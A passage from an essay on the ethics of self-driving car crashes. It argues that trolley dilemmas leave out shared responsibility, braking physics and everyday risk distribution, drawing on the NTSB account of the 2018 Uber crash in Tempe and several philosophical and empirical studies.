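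Trolley dilemmas therefore favour utilitarianism when researchers use a single dilemma to find or justify a selection rule, but not when they compare cases, a method philosophers developed largely to show where maximising goes wrong. The charge of thinness is harder to answer. By comparing the tram, the surgeon and the footbridge, we can learn that a car should not do just anything to save more people, but not how many riders would stop wearing helmets in response to its selection rule.

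## Who acts and who is answerable when a self-driving car crashes

A trolley dilemma has one agent, who stands at a switch and has a few seconds to decide. No one is in that position when a self-driving car crashes. By then, engineers have decided how its software treats objects it can't identify, managers have decided how much testing is enough, regulators have decided what to require of the company, and an owner or operator has decided to take the car out. Critics object that the dilemma leaves out all these people, so anyone who asks only what the car should do may never ask what those people should have done.

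### Deciding in advance

*The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars* (2016), by Nyholm and Jilles Smids, is a well-known statement of this objection. It describes three differences between trolley cases and the programming of cars.

One difference between trolley cases and self-driving car crashes is who decides, and when. The philosopher Antti Kauppinen (2020), in *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?*, says that the agent in a trolley case responds once, in real time, while the people who program a car choose a general algorithm before any emergency arises. Nyholm (2018), in *The ethics of crashes with self-driving cars*, emphasises that a trolley dilemma stipulates that only a few facts matter, while people designing a real car can't ignore the rest.

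We can fairly hold a company to a higher standard because it decides in advance. We would forgive a bystander who panicked and froze, but a company can't say it was rushed into a setting that its engineers had months to review. It also has options the bystander lacks, such as adding a sensor, lowering the car's top speed or postponing the launch.

The trolley comparison can accommodate a difference in timing, since a philosopher can easily imagine someone who sets the switch in advance, as in Kamm's case of the self-driving ambulance. The number of agents is harder to accommodate, because each controls only part of the outcome and relies on the others. An engineer may tolerate a weakness in the software because she expects an operator to catch its mistakes. A manager may then cut the number of operators because he expects the software to need less watching. Each decision could look reasonable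 to the person making it, even though the combination is dangerous, and a choice between two tracks can't represent that.

The second difference is responsibility. Nyholm notes that when a student in an ethics class asks whether you would go to jail for pushing the man off the footbridge, the teacher usually says to set that aside and concentrate on the right choice. After a real crash, people immediately ask who is responsible. Google admitted partial responsibility when one of its cars hit a bus in 2016, and promised to make its software better at predicting what buses do. Tesla denied all responsibility for Joshua Brown's death, but promised better sensors. In both cases people wanted to know what the company would change, as well as whether it was to blame.

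Nyholm and Smids's remaining difference is that trolley cases stipulate outcomes, whereas designers have to estimate risks.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, outside a crosswalk. A Volvo that Uber was testing in self-driving mode hit her at 39 miles per hour, and she became the first pedestrian to die in a collision with a self-driving car. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what the software did.

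| Seconds before impact | How the software classified her | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Nowhere, or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere, then along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
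| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The sensors had detected the woman in plenty of time. But whenever the software changed its classification of her, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it kept treating her as a new object even though she was walking steadily across the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and its designers had not accounted for jaywalkers. Yet Uber trained its operators to watch for jaywalkers, and operators told investigators that they encountered them routinely.

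The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact and suppressed braking for one second. Uber's engineers had included this delay because they worried that false alarms would cause violent, unnecessary manoeuvres. The software was supposed to check the hazard during the delay while the operator took over, but it didn't alert her when the delay began. After that second, the car would have braked as hard as the design permitted if this could still have prevented a collision. Otherwise it was designed to sound an alarm and slow gradually, rather than brake hard to reduce the severity of the impact.

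Engineers had chosen to cap the car's deceleration at 7 metres per second squared, although police calculated that it could have averaged about 9 metres per second squared on that road. They had also capped the rate at which deceleration could build up at 5 metres per second cubed. Reaching the maximum would have taken 7/5 = 1.4 seconds, which was longer than the time remaining even without the delay.

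The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which switched off automatically whenever Uber's system was driving. Both companies regarded the two systems as incompatible, because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk across the road. Its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the results may overstate how well its system would have worked. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and worked out with Volvo which braking commands should take priority, so the two systems could operate together.

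### One operator and many decisions

The operator, who was the last safeguard, was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB concluded that she would probably have had time to avoid it or make it less severe if she had been paying attention.

Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. It then gave both jobs to one operator, which allowed it to run more cars. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, including General Motors' affiliate Cruise, used two people. A camera in each Uber car recorded the operator, but managers rarely checked the recordings. When they did, between April 2017 and February 2018, they found 18 operators breaking the ban on phones. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings before the crash. Uber's self-driving unit employed more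 than a thousand people but had no safety division and no formal safety plan.

Public authorities had made decisions too. Arizona's governor allowed testing in 2015 without requiring companies to apply for permission. A new order, issued 17 days before the crash, required a written statement of compliance only from companies testing cars with nobody inside, so Uber did not have to submit one. The federal regulator had published safety guidance, but companies could choose whether to report how they followed it.

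None of these decisions required choosing between victims. At one point the software planned a path around Herzberg, and the NTSB doesn't mention anyone this would have endangered. Braking earlier would not have required sacrificing anyone either.

When Uber's engineers suppressed the braking, they were setting a policy for every journey, and they could have reduced the risk both to people in front of the car and to people in and behind it. A defender of the template claim might still see a trade-off. A car that brakes hard for no reason may be hit from behind, so the delay arguably protected people in and behind the car at the expense of people in front. After the crash, however, Uber removed the delay, limited its test cars to 25 miles per hour, and reported no increase in false alarms. One crash can't prove that cars never face crash dilemmas, but in this one, someone looking for the right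 selection rule would have missed every decision that could have saved Herzberg.

In 2019 an Arizona county attorney found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The operator was the only person charged. A grand jury indicted her for negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to a lesser charge, endangerment, and received three years of supervised probation.

Stilgoe borrows the phrase "moral crumple zone" for people who take the blame when a technology fails, much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. The phrase only partly fits this operator. She was watching television while responsible for an experimental vehicle, so it wasn't unfair to hold her answerable. But Uber had designed a system that depended on her attention in an emergency, and it seldom checked whether she was attentive.

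The NTSB's explanation of the crash covers more people and organizations than the prosecution did. It gives the operator's inattention as the probable cause. The contributing factors it lists are Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to guard against the complacency that automation encourages, along with Herzberg's crossing and Arizona's insufficient oversight. The agency's rules bar it from assigning blame, so these findings don't rank guilt. It investigates to find out what to change, and for that purpose Uber's lack of a safety division can matter as much as the operator's phone use.

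### The people in the road are agents too

The people on the track in a trolley case are passive, and, as Kamm observed, the classic cases treat them all as equally innocent. Real road users run red lights, speed and step out without looking, and sometimes create the danger a self-driving car has to respond to. Kauppinen argues that such conduct can change who ought to bear the harm.

Kauppinen relies on the idea of liability to harm. A person is liable if it is fairer for her to bear a risk because she is responsible for creating it. She need not deserve to suffer, or even be to blame, but on this view we don't wrong her if an unavoidable harm falls on her instead of on someone who did nothing to cause it. Kauppinen adapts the idea from Jeff McMahan's work on self-defence, in which responsibility requires voluntarily doing something that foreseeably endangers others. Following Helen Frowe,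 he adds that the person must have had a reasonable alternative.

In Kauppinen's main example, three students racing each other jump over a wall in front of a truck. The driver can't brake in time. There is a wall on her left, and a man is walking back to work on the footpath to her right. If only the number of deaths mattered, she should steer towards the man. Kauppinen thinks this would be wrong, because the students' recklessness created the danger and the man had no part in it. If all four were innocent, Kauppinen would want her to hit one person rather than three.

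He supports this judgement by imagining that the people at risk could deflect the truck. The man on the footpath could permissibly send it back towards the students to save himself, but they could not permissibly send it towards him. Anyone who thinks that numbers settle the case has to explain why these two acts seem so different.

Liability comes in degrees, and it is less clear how liable careful people are. McMahan imagines a driver who maintains his car well and always drives alertly, but a freak event sends the car towards a pedestrian. McMahan thinks even this driver is slightly liable, only because he chose to do something risky. Many people will doubt that a driver who took every precaution has a weaker claim to safety than the pedestrian, although he did choose to drive.

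Kauppinen doesn't assume that McMahan's theory is true, but one of his conclusions about cars relies on a similar idea. He argues that merely choosing to use a self-driving car typically makes a person liable to some degree, and infers that designers should, by default, put a higher chance of harm on the user than on an innocent outsider. By his own test, this shouldn't apply to someone who had no reasonable alternative, such as a patient who could get to hospital in time only by using the car. It is also hard to see how it could apply to a small child in the back seat.

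Such distinctions would be hard for software to make. The truck driver in Kauppinen's example can tell what is going on from the students' appearance and the time of year. If the same three people had jumped over the wall to escape a fire, they would have had no reasonable alternative and so would not be liable, but a car's sensors would detect the same three bodies moving at the same speed. Kauppinen thinks that humans, though fallible, are better at these quick judgements. He considers this a reason to restrict self-driving cars where they mix with people, but one that must be weighed against the lives that safer driving would save. He may overrate the human advantage, because a driver with one second to react will often brake or swerve without working out whose fault the danger is.

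Designers could use a cruder test, such as whether someone is crossing legally, which was one of the factors in the Moral Machine. Herzberg's case shows that this test is a poor guide to fault. She was crossing illegally near signs directing pedestrians to the crosswalk, and the NTSB thought that methamphetamine might have impaired her judgement. But the median beside the crash site had a brick pattern that looked like a path, which the city later replaced with rocks. Even with toxicology results and video, investigators could not establish whether she had failed to see the car, misjudged its speed or assumed it would brake. Uber's software had less than six seconds to assess the situation, and it failed to identify her as a pedestrian.

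Even if she was liable to some degree, that wouldn't justify the car's failure to brake for her. Liability helps decide who should bear an unavoidable harm, but nobody had to be harmed here.

### What is right and who is to blame

Defenders of trolley dilemmas can reply that the objection confuses what someone ought to do with who is answerable afterwards. The answers to these two questions can differ. In another of Kauppinen's examples, a terrorist has secretly wired a bathroom light switch to a bomb. The person who flips the switch sets off the explosion, but nobody should blame him, because he couldn't have known.

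We often have to answer the first question before we can answer the second. We can't say whether Uber's engineers were at fault for suppressing the brakes until we know what braking rule they should have written. So the teacher who tells a student to forget about jail is taking the questions in a sensible order. Kauppinen also keeps them apart, since he is interested in how responsibility for a danger affects the right action, not in who is to blame for wrongful harm.

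This reply is a good answer to the complaint that trolley dilemmas ignore courts, insurance and compensation, because an idealisation can leave those out without distorting the choice it is meant to study.

Responsibility for creating the danger, however, does affect how a driver should steer. Whether the truck driver may hit three people to spare one depends partly on what the three did, so anyone who sets all responsibility aside will get the wrong answer. Philosophers can correct this by adding the missing facts to the case, as Thomson did with her workmen and picnicker. The mistake is relying on the standard case, in which nobody on the tracks has done anything to create the danger.

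The reply is weakest when leaving out responsibility also leaves out who is acting. Thomson's bystander finds a trolley already moving and, if he leaves the switch alone, lets five people die. A company that puts a car on the road can't claim to be in the same position. If the car stays in its lane and runs someone over, the company is much more like Foot's tram driver, whose own vehicle is the threat. The distinction between doing and allowing harm is still useful in Keeling's example, where the skidding motorcyclist threatens the crowd. A company whose car merely brakes could say that it allowed those deaths, but it couldn't say this about a person its own car hit.

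If a human driver froze for a second, we would call it a failure to act, but Uber's car in Tempe lost a second because engineers had written the delay into its software, for reasons they could state. A default is also something the company has done, even when, as Hübner and White note, it merely results from the car's general control system.

The public seems to agree. At the 2016 Paris motor show, Mercedes representative Christoph von Hugo said the company's self-driving cars would always put their occupants first. After an outcry, he said his remarks had been taken out of context, and Nyholm reports that the company ended up leaving the matter to others, such as regulators. That position was safer, but any car Mercedes sold in the meantime would still have to respond to a pedestrian in some way.

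Companies also have interests that the bystander lacks. *Autonomous Vehicles Business Ethics and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic* (2020) doubts that firms will comply with ethical restrictions that reduce their profits, because they typically respond to what consumers want. If Kauppinen is right that users should bear more of the risk, carmakers have a commercial reason to do the opposite, because their customers are the users and not the pedestrians. The trolley problem gives us no reason to look for this conflict of interest, since the bystander at the switch is disinterested.

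Nyholm describes a proposal by Giuseppe Contissa and colleagues to give cars an "ethical knob" that users could set to match their own moral preferences. This might make it easier to hold users responsible for a crash, since they would have chosen the setting. Lin calls user-selected ethics a terrible idea, because some people might choose on racist grounds. Nyholm considers a compromise in which users could choose within limits, for example by being more altruistic than the rules require. Someone would still have to set those limits, and the manufacturer would have to choose a default for the many owners who never change the setting.

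## Whether cars face such choices, and how driving distributes risk

Who should bear the harm in a crash matters to a carmaker only if its car can still affect who gets hurt. The argument for the template claim assumes that in some crashes every option harms someone, and that software can control whom the car hits in at least some of them. The philosophers Johannes Himmelreich and Rebecca Davnall have argued against these premises by looking at how cars move and stop.

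### Too fast to stop, too fast to choose

In Keeling's summary of Himmelreich's 2018 argument, a car going slowly enough to make a meaningful decision is unlikely to face a dilemma, and a car going fast enough to face one probably lacks the control to decide who gets hurt. A slow car might still hit somebody, but its options would be unequal, because a speed that kills a pedestrian may only injure a passenger if the car hits a wall instead. Mechanical failure may not create a dilemma either, because whatever disables the brakes could also disable the steering or the software. Himmelreich presented the argument as a worry, not a proof, because it depends on engineering facts.

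Some simple physics shows how far the worry goes. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 10 metres ahead of a car that takes 0.2 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared. The speed at which it reaches her, vₕ, is given by

vₕ² = v² − 2a(s − vt),

where v is the car's initial speed, a its deceleration, s the distance to the pedestrian and t the reaction time. If the right-hand side is negative, the car stops before it gets to her.

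| Initial speed | Distance covered before the brakes act | Speed on reaching the pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 2.8 m | About 34.5 km/h |
| 40 km/h | 2.2 m | About 14 km/h |
| 30 km/h | 1.7 m | Stops about 3.4 m short |

A car that starts braking at 50 km/h instead of 40 hits the pedestrian about 20 km/h faster, because braking over a given distance reduces the square of the speed by a fixed amount. Below about 38 km/h, the car stops before reaching her. The decision that most affects her is therefore how fast to drive before she appears.

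At 50 km/h the car reaches her about 0.8 seconds after she steps out. Software that replans many times a second can consider several new paths in that time, but the car doesn't have enough road or grip to follow most of them. If it used all its grip to steer and none to brake, it would move just under a metre sideways before reaching her. A car 1.8 metres wide has to move about 1.15 metres to miss someone half a metre wide in the middle of its path, so it would still hit her at nearly 50 km/h. It could miss her if she were near the edge of its path. Himmelreich's point holds for the pedestrian in the middle, but control shrinks gradually as the distance gets shorter, and some cars in some crashes will still have a little control.

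The Tempe crash doesn't test his argument, because the sensors there had detected Elaine Herzberg in plenty of time.

### Why braking in a straight line is usually safest

In *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem Using Risk Theory*, Davnall (2019) accepts that a car may have to choose between two collisions, but denies that this is a dilemma. She reduces the published examples to one generic case, in which a properly serviced car detects an imminent collision and has to decide whether to swerve as it brakes. It will hit something either way, and neither obstacle is another vehicle. She argues that the car should brake as hard as it can in a straight line, almost regardless of what is in front of it.

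Her main reason is how tyres grip. The part of a rolling tyre that touches the road is momentarily at rest relative to it, so static friction holds it there. If the wheel locks, the tyre slides, and the friction becomes kinetic, which is weaker. Braking and steering both use the same limited static friction, and a car skids if together they need more than is available. A car that swerves must therefore brake less hard or risk skidding, and if it hits something, it will usually be moving faster than if it had only braked.

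Davnall cites a study by Erik Rosén and Ulrich Sander, who found that a pedestrian's risk of death at an impact speed of 50 km/h was more than twice the risk at 40 km/h and more than five times the risk at 30 km/h. A skidding car may spin and hit something side-on, which is much worse for the people inside than a frontal impact. She cites figures from D. C. Richards that give a driver whose speed changes by 30 miles per hour in a collision a 3% risk of death if the impact is frontal and 25% if it is on the driver's side.

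Swerving is also harder for other people to predict than braking. If a group of schoolchildren has run into the road, they may jump back onto the pavement just as the car steers towards it. A car that brakes in its lane does what drivers and pedestrians expect, and what road law generally requires of human drivers. Andrew Chatham, an engineer on Google's self-driving project, said in 2016 that "the answer is almost always 'slam on the brakes'", but Davnall later found that few writers on the dilemmas had considered braking.

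Most of those writers don't mention braking. One way to make sense of their cases is to assume the brakes have failed, as the Moral Machine's designers did explicitly. Davnall thinks brake failure is a poor basis for a general policy, because it is rare in modern cars and seldom comes without warning, and a self-driving car could monitor its brakes and require servicing. The Moral Machine's designers made the two options equally bad by ruling out braking, which would normally make one of them better.

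A car would also have difficulty getting the information it needs to justify a swerve. Software cannot identify someone as a criminal or an executive, two of the types in the Moral Machine, from their clothes. It would have to continuously check databases about everyone nearby, because there would be no time to do so once a crash was imminent. Davnall regards that as a massive breach of privacy. Even counting people is difficult, since a car's sensors detect a crowd from the side and may miss people standing at the back.

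Her argument is weaker when the difference in numbers is large. A car may be unable to tell whether there are two people on the pavement or three, but it can probably tell one from twenty. She admits that it is tempting to think some number of people ahead would justify a swerve. Her replies about hidden pedestrians and varying frailty make that number uncertain, but they don't show that it doesn't exist.

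The physics also depends on speed and distance more than she allows. Braking and steering forces act roughly at right angles, so they share the grip according to

b² + c² ≤ g²,

where b is the braking deceleration, c the sideways acceleration and g the most the tyres can provide. Gentle steering is cheap under this rule. A car that uses 60% of its grip to steer still has 80% for braking. In the example at 50 km/h, that mixture would move the car about 0.7 metres sideways and bring it to the pedestrian at about 38 km/h instead of 34.5.

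At motorway speeds, steering reduces braking even less. A car doing 100 km/h with the same brakes and reaction time needs about 61 metres to stop. If an obstacle appears 45 metres ahead, a car braking in a straight line reaches it at about 53 km/h. Moving two metres to the side while braking uses only about a sixth of the available grip and raises that speed by about 1 km/h. This swerve is not sharp for the car's speed, contrary to Davnall's claim that any steering to avoid something within the stopping distance will be. It is still riskier than braking in a straight line, because real roads have bumps and wet patches and the car needs room to straighten up afterwards. But if there is also someone in the space the car would swerve into, tyre grip gives little reason to prefer either option, and the question of whom to hit arises again.

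Davnall limits her solution to crashes involving one vehicle. If a heavy truck veers into the car's path, braking does little to reduce the force of the collision, and she accepts that mounting a low kerb before stopping may be safer. In another of her examples, a loose tarpaulin blows into the path of a car with a truck close behind it, and braking hard might cause a worse crash than driving into the tarpaulin. She still thinks an emergency stop is good enough to consider as a general policy in such cases, but calls her justification incomplete. Keeling's example, in which a bus swerves into the car's lane on a bridge, also involves a second vehicle, so her solution doesn't cover it.

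Lawlor also concludes that cars generally should not swerve, but he argues from moral and legal responsibility. Unlike Davnall's argument, his would still apply if better tyres and sensors made swerving safe for the car, because the swerve would still impose a risk on someone else.

### Keeling's four replies

Keeling defends trolley dilemmas against four arguments, including Himmelreich's. According to what Keeling calls the Not Going to Happen Argument, trolley dilemmas are irrelevant because cars will never face them. Keeling doubts this claim about cars but grants it for the sake of argument. The conclusion still doesn't follow without a further premise, that a type of case is relevant only if cars will encounter it. He argues that this premise is false by comparison with the ideal gas law, which helps to predict how real gases behave although none of them is ideal. Keeling thinks moral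 properties can work in the same way. If killing is worse than letting die in an idealised case, it is reasonable to expect the difference to matter in a messy one.

Julian de Freitas, Sam Anthony and George Alvarez wrote that the main safety goal for any driver is to avoid harm, and that considering trolley dilemmas is very unlikely to make cars better at it. Keeling agrees about the engineering, and compares the complaint to criticising a hammer for being a bad screwdriver. But he thinks the dilemmas can test whether avoiding harm is the right goal. If harm were all that mattered, he argues, a surgeon would have to kill one patient to save five. This is a good objection to the view that only harm matters, but de Freitas and his colleagues called avoiding harm the *main* safety goal, which is compatible with believing that the surgeon should not operate.

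The Moral Difference Argument has a simple version and a stronger one. The simple version is that trolley dilemmas leave out things that matter in real crashes, such as who caused the danger and what a manufacturer owes its passengers. Keeling replies that this shows only that the dilemmas can't provide the whole answer. If the difference between a car killing someone and letting him die matters, it still matters when other factors are present.

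The stronger version, which Keeling finds in Nyholm and Smids, holds that reasoning about risk is different in kind from reasoning about outcomes that are certain. Keeling replies that expected value depends on both the probability and the moral value of each outcome. He argues that trolley dilemmas help to settle the moral values, while engineers work out the probabilities. He adds that there is no point in discussing expected utility before we know what utility is.

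Davnall rejects this division. She follows Barbara Fried, a legal scholar who argued in 2012 for "killing the trolley problem", and borrows her example of a city deciding whether to build a sports stadium. Construction on that scale always carries some small risk that a worker will die. If we settle the values first and add the risks later, the city seems to be asking whether it may exchange a worker's life for entertainment. The planners are actually deciding how much to spend on safety, and they can't state that question without mentioning risk. The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson similarly holds that deciding what risks we may impose on one person to save another is part of the moral thinking, not a calculation to do afterward.

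In Keeling's formula, an absolute constraint against killing would give killing a value of minus infinity. Any action with the slightest chance of killing someone would then have an expected value of minus infinity too, and nobody could drive. Suppose instead that killing one person is as bad as letting k people die. Refusing to kill one person to save five suggests that k is greater than five. Now imagine that a car could prevent a 10% chance of a death it would otherwise merely allow, by doing something that has a 1% chance of killing a bystander. The formula permits this if 0.01k is less than 0.1, which means k must be less than ten. It would therefore permit the action if k were six but not if k were twenty, and the trolley dilemma doesn't settle which value is right.

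Some wrongs can't appear in a trolley dilemma, because everyone in it knows exactly what will happen. Many people would say that a driver who speeds past a school and hits nobody has still wronged the children he endangered. Keeling's formula can account for this wrong, because he defines outcomes broadly enough to include facts about what kind of action someone performed. But a trolley dilemma could never have shown that the formula should include it.

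According to the Impossible Deliberation Argument, trolley dilemmas presuppose a car that follows explicit principles, whereas much driving software learns from data. Keeling rejects this argument too. A defender of the dilemmas could reply that people still choose what a learning system is rewarded for, and need some view of what is right to choose well. That reply supports a role for moral argument, but not for a selection rule that a programmer could code directly.

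According to the Wrong Question Argument, the values in a car's software should be a political compromise between the people the car affects, so looking for the morally correct answer is a mistake. Keeling rejects this argument too. People negotiating a compromise need reasons for what they ask, and thinking about cases can provide some. But they might reasonably settle on a rule that none of them considers morally best, and they could not identify that rule from any judgement about a trolley dilemma.

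The comparison with gases also suggests when an idealisation will mislead. The ideal gas law ignores the attraction between particles. It works well when a gas is thin and warm, because the particles are mostly too far apart to affect one another. As the gas gets colder and denser, the attraction becomes important and the gas eventually turns into a liquid, which the law can't predict. An idealisation misleads when the factors it omits would greatly change the relation being studied. A philosopher can leave braking out of a crash scenario when asking whether killing is worse than letting die, but an engineer deciding whether a car should swerve has to include it, because braking usually makes one option better than the other.

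### Planning with partial knowledge

In a 2016 paper, Goodall urged a move away from trolley problems and toward risk management. On that approach, designers estimate how likely each kind of harm is and how bad it would be, and try to keep the combination acceptable throughout a journey, not only in emergencies.

Heather Roff develops a similar view in her Brookings paper, starting from the mathematics of planning when the state of the road is uncertain. In her account, a car makes a sequence of decisions, and each changes the information and options it will have next, whereas a person at a trolley switch makes only one decision. As an example of planning ahead, she describes being tired while writing a paper. A nap looks like the best immediate choice, but she'll get more sleep in total if she drinks a coffee, finishes the paper and goes to bed early.

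Suppose a self-driving car approaches a woman standing at the kerb and initially estimates a 2% probability that she will step out. If she does, the harm will be 50 units if the car has kept its speed and 10 if it has slowed down. Slowing also causes a delay, counted as 2 units of harm, whether or not she steps out. The expected harm is 0.02 × 50 = 1 unit if the car keeps its speed and 2 + 0.02 × 10 = 2.2 units if it slows, so the car keeps its speed.

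Then she turns her head towards the road. If half of the people about to cross do this, but only a tenth of the others, the probability that she will step out rises to about 9%. The expected loss is now about 4.6 for keeping speed and 2.9 for slowing, so the car slows. It does so whenever the probability is above 5%. If the designers had valued the delay at 1 unit instead of 2, that threshold would have been 2.5%, and the car would slow for many more people who never meant to cross. Setting that value is a moral decision about how much inconvenience a stranger's safety is worth, although the car never has to choose a victim.

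Roff also explains why training a car on trolley dilemmas would be difficult. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University let a drone crash 11,500 times to learn to navigate, but nobody can let a car learn about collisions with pedestrians that way. A company could simulate the dilemmas, but somebody would have to tell the system which outcomes were right, and philosophers don't agree on that. She warns that even then the system might behave unpredictably in a situation unlike any it had encountered.

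She concludes that we should examine the objectives engineers give their systems and consider effects beyond the road, on shops, public space and poor districts. Home delivery by self-driving car, for instance, may mostly help affluent people who already live near good shops. She goes too far in saying that trolley problems have no place in these choices. An engineer writing a reward function that weighs harm to a passenger against harm to a pedestrian still needs to know whether it matters who created the danger, and comparing simple cases is one way to think about that.

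### Where a car sits in its lane

Krügel and Uhl (2022), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, argue that self-driving cars distribute risk in regular traffic whether or not anyone has designed them to, and that braking doesn't avoid the ethical questions. They call this a continuous trolley problem. When a car overtakes a cyclist, moving left gives the cyclist more room but brings the car's passenger closer to oncoming traffic. The car can take any number of positions within the lane, and each divides the risk differently.

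Here are two such positions, with risks in invented units that combine the probability of an injury with its severity.

| Position | Risk to the cyclist | Risk to the passenger | Total | Highest individual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, closer to the cyclist | 4 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| B, further from the cyclist | 3 | 3 | 6 | 3 |

A planner that minimises total risk chooses A, while one that protects whoever is worst off chooses B, because the cyclist's 4 units under A are the largest risk anyone bears. B also treats the two people equally. If, as Kauppinen argues, the user of a self-driving car should bear more of the risk than an outsider, that is another reason to prefer B, since A puts four-fifths of the risk on the cyclist.

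None of these principles is satisfactory on its own. Minimising the total would allow a car to put nearly all the risk on cyclists if that lowered the total slightly. Protecting the worst-off person ignores how many others are at risk. It would rank a position that put 2.9 units on each of ten people above position B, though the total would be 29 instead of 6. Equality alone would allow a car to put the same enormous risk on everyone.

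Geisslinger and colleagues responded in 2021 by combining all three in a single cost function for planning a car's path. They wanted a method for every situation on public roads and not only for unavoidable crashes. In a simplified form of the idea, the planner gives each path a cost

C = α × total risk + β × highest risk + γ × difference in risk,

and takes the path with the lowest cost. Position A costs 5α + 4β + 3γ and position B costs 6α + 3β, so the planner chooses B whenever β + 3γ is greater than α. If only the total counts, it chooses A. If all three weights are equal, A costs 12 and B costs 9, so it chooses B.

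The same function can handle a crash dilemma, which is a situation in which every path has a high cost. This is an advantage over a selection rule written only for emergencies, because the car doesn't have to recognise when a crash has become unavoidable and switch to a different set of principles. But the function doesn't determine what α, β and γ should be. Critics have objected that planners of this general type hide how their designers chose the principles and resolved conflicts between them.

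### Studies of ordinary driving

Himmelreich wanted ethicists to pay more attention to mundane situations, such as a crossing with a poor view or a left turn across oncoming traffic. A human driver handles these by feel and affects few people, but a company has to specify how its cars will handle them, and its decision applies to every car that runs its software. Suppose driving slightly less cautiously at crossings saves one second each time but raises the risk of a death from 1 to 1.1 in every 100 million crossings. Over ten billion crossings, passengers would save about 317 years in total and ten more people would die, though no single crossing would look like a dilemma.

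Studies have found that human drivers yield less readily to some groups of pedestrians than others, so copying them would not be neutral. Leaving the matter to a company's lawyers would not be neutral either. Himmelreich points out that damages in the United States depend partly on the income a victim's dependants lose. A company that wanted to keep its expected payouts constant would therefore have a reason to make its cars drive more carefully in rich districts than in poor ones.

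For *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 experts, twelve from universities and six from industry, about what self-driving cars should do in everyday traffic. The researchers showed them a scenario in which a self-driving car comes up behind a cyclist going half as fast. Double yellow lines prohibit overtaking, the opposite lane is empty, and the passenger has to get to an important meeting.

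The experts' answers produced thirteen categories of reasons. They consistently put safety first but were more flexible about the law, and they weighed efficiency, comfort and public acceptance against each other depending on the circumstances. Suryana and colleagues used these answers to derive a framework in which a car may break a traffic rule when strict obedience would undermine something more important and there is a good justification. The researchers recruited the experts through their own networks and referrals, so the sample can't show how widely specialists share these views. Still, the answers show that experts can disagree with a traffic rule when nobody is about to die.

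A related group, Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues, simulated a similar scene in *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons* (2025). A cyclist rides at 5 km/h on a narrow road with a limit of 30 km/h. The car can stay behind her or overtake with a small, medium or large gap. The simulation scores each path from three points of view. The policymaker wants the car to stay in its lane, the driver wants to save time, and the cyclist wants space and doesn't want a car following her closely. The overall score is a weighted sum of the three.

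With equal weights, overtaking with the smallest gap scored highest and staying behind scored lowest. Other weights changed which option scored highest. The equal-weights result is surprising because the cyclist's safety and comfort get a third of the weight, but the scoring formulas help explain it. Once a car is too close, each further metre it intrudes on the cyclist's space multiplies her score at that moment by about 0.82. Once the driver has run out of patience, ten more seconds behind her multiply his score by about 0.14. The cyclist's score falls just as steeply if the car follows her for too long. Ten seconds of waiting can therefore lower the scores much more than passing a metre too close, because of the constants in the formulas as well as the adjustable weights.

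Suryana and colleagues include a "balance function" to stop anyone from being left out. It equals 1 when all three parties have equal weight, 0.487 when one has 0.6 and the others 0.2 each, and zero when anyone has no weight. But it depends only on the weights, so for any given weights it multiplies the scores of all four paths by the same factor. It penalises an unfair setting without changing which path scores highest under that setting, unless it makes every score zero. A cyclist with little weight would therefore get no extra room from it.

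Considering risks instead of crashes makes the choices more realistic, but they still affect who gets hurt. If a company's cars overtake cyclists millions of times, where the cars position themselves on the road will eventually affect how many cyclists and passengers are injured, even though no car ever selected a victim. The company decided how to divide that harm when it set the weights for safety and travel time. To defend its decision to an injured cyclist, it would have to explain why it gave her safety the weight it did relative to a passenger's safety or a few seconds of his time.

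## What people's answers to dilemmas can justify

According to the last premise of the argument for the template claim, people's judgements about stylised cases are good evidence of what a rule should be. A company that accepts this premise might tell an injured cyclist that it gave her safety the weight it did because it had asked the public. But judgements about such cases could be evidence of three different things: what the public will accept, what people value, or what is right.

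Researchers could test a prediction about what the public will accept against sales, complaints and protests. To show that an answer reveals a value, they would have to show at least that people answer roughly the same way when the question is reworded. Even a consistent answer could be morally wrong, because people can hold a prejudice sincerely and predictably.

### Letting people choose equal treatment

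The Moral Machine made visitors choose which group to spare, so they could not answer that a car should treat both groups equally. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested how much this mattered. They randomly assigned 2,352 people in the United States and Britain to one of two sets of questions. One offered only two options, such as killing men to save women or the reverse, and the other added the option of treating both groups equally. Of the participants given two options, 87.7% saved the women, while 97.9% of those given three chose equal treatment.

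These figures are compatible. Someone who thinks a person's sex shouldn't matter still has to break the tie between two options, and most people apparently broke it the same way. A forced choice can therefore reveal a leaning that people may not want a car to act on.

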